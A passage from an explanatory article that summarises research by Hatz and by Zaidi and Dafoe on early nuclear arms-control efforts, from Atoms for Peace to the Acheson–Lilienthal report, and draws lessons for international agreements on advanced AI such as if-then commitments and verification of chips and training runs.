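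Even with third countries, the results were mixed. Hatz notes that Atoms for Peace sped up proliferation in some cases. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States. The nuclear powers also promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue disarmament. Countries without the bomb have complained ever since that the nuclear powers have not done so, but they have no good way to enforce the promise. China would face the same difficulty after accepting an American offer.

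Hatz sees further obstacles to copying the bargain for AI. Inspectors can tell weapons-grade uranium from reactor fuel, but AI has no obvious equivalent of that distinction, and nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced model is safe. She suggests "if-then commitments", under which developers continue their work until tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, and then take precautions they agreed on beforehand. The rule would apply to both the leader and the follower, but it depends on tests that both trust.

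### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that the proposals of 1946 got as far as they did. Senior officials in the United States, which then had a nuclear monopoly, seriously considered handing the technology to an international body. Fear of the bomb and the recent experience of a terrible war had made radical ideas respectable. People who now dismiss a treaty on superintelligence as politically impossible may therefore be too confident, especially if a frightening incident comes first.

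But such support can disappear quickly. Many officials backed international control only while it was popular or did them no harm, and the exposure of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 turned much of the public and the political elite against it. Stimson made his proposal when he was about to retire and had little to lose. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that advocates of idealistic policies look for officials who are leaving office.

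The events of 1945 to 1949 also show the risk of relying on a technical solution that does not exist yet. The Acheson–Lilienthal report expressed hope that engineers could "denature" uranium and plutonium, making them useless for bombs but still good for power stations. Denaturing never worked well enough to rely on. Today's plans for checking AI chips or monitoring training runs may work better, but a government should test them before relying on them for its security.

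Inspection also involved a deeper conflict, because any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb, and Stalin would have seen that as a threat to his survival. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have satisfied both sides. They think better diplomacy would probably not have been enough and that international control would have needed very different circumstances. Some of the circumstances they list, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, fit the case for a decisive lead. Others count against it. For instance, if the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, they might have found it easier to agree on matching limits.

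The period from 1945 to 1949 is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, so the paper puts more weight on how officials reasoned than on the failure of the talks. It also draws on much less material about the Soviet side than the American. AI differs from the bomb in ways that mostly make control harder. Private companies build it, it is already valuable throughout the economy, and its dangers are less obvious than a destroyed city. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more nuclear weapons, but there may be no point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

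A few differences from 1945 are more encouraging. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did then, and that their interests conflict less completely. They wrote this in 2021, before the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China.
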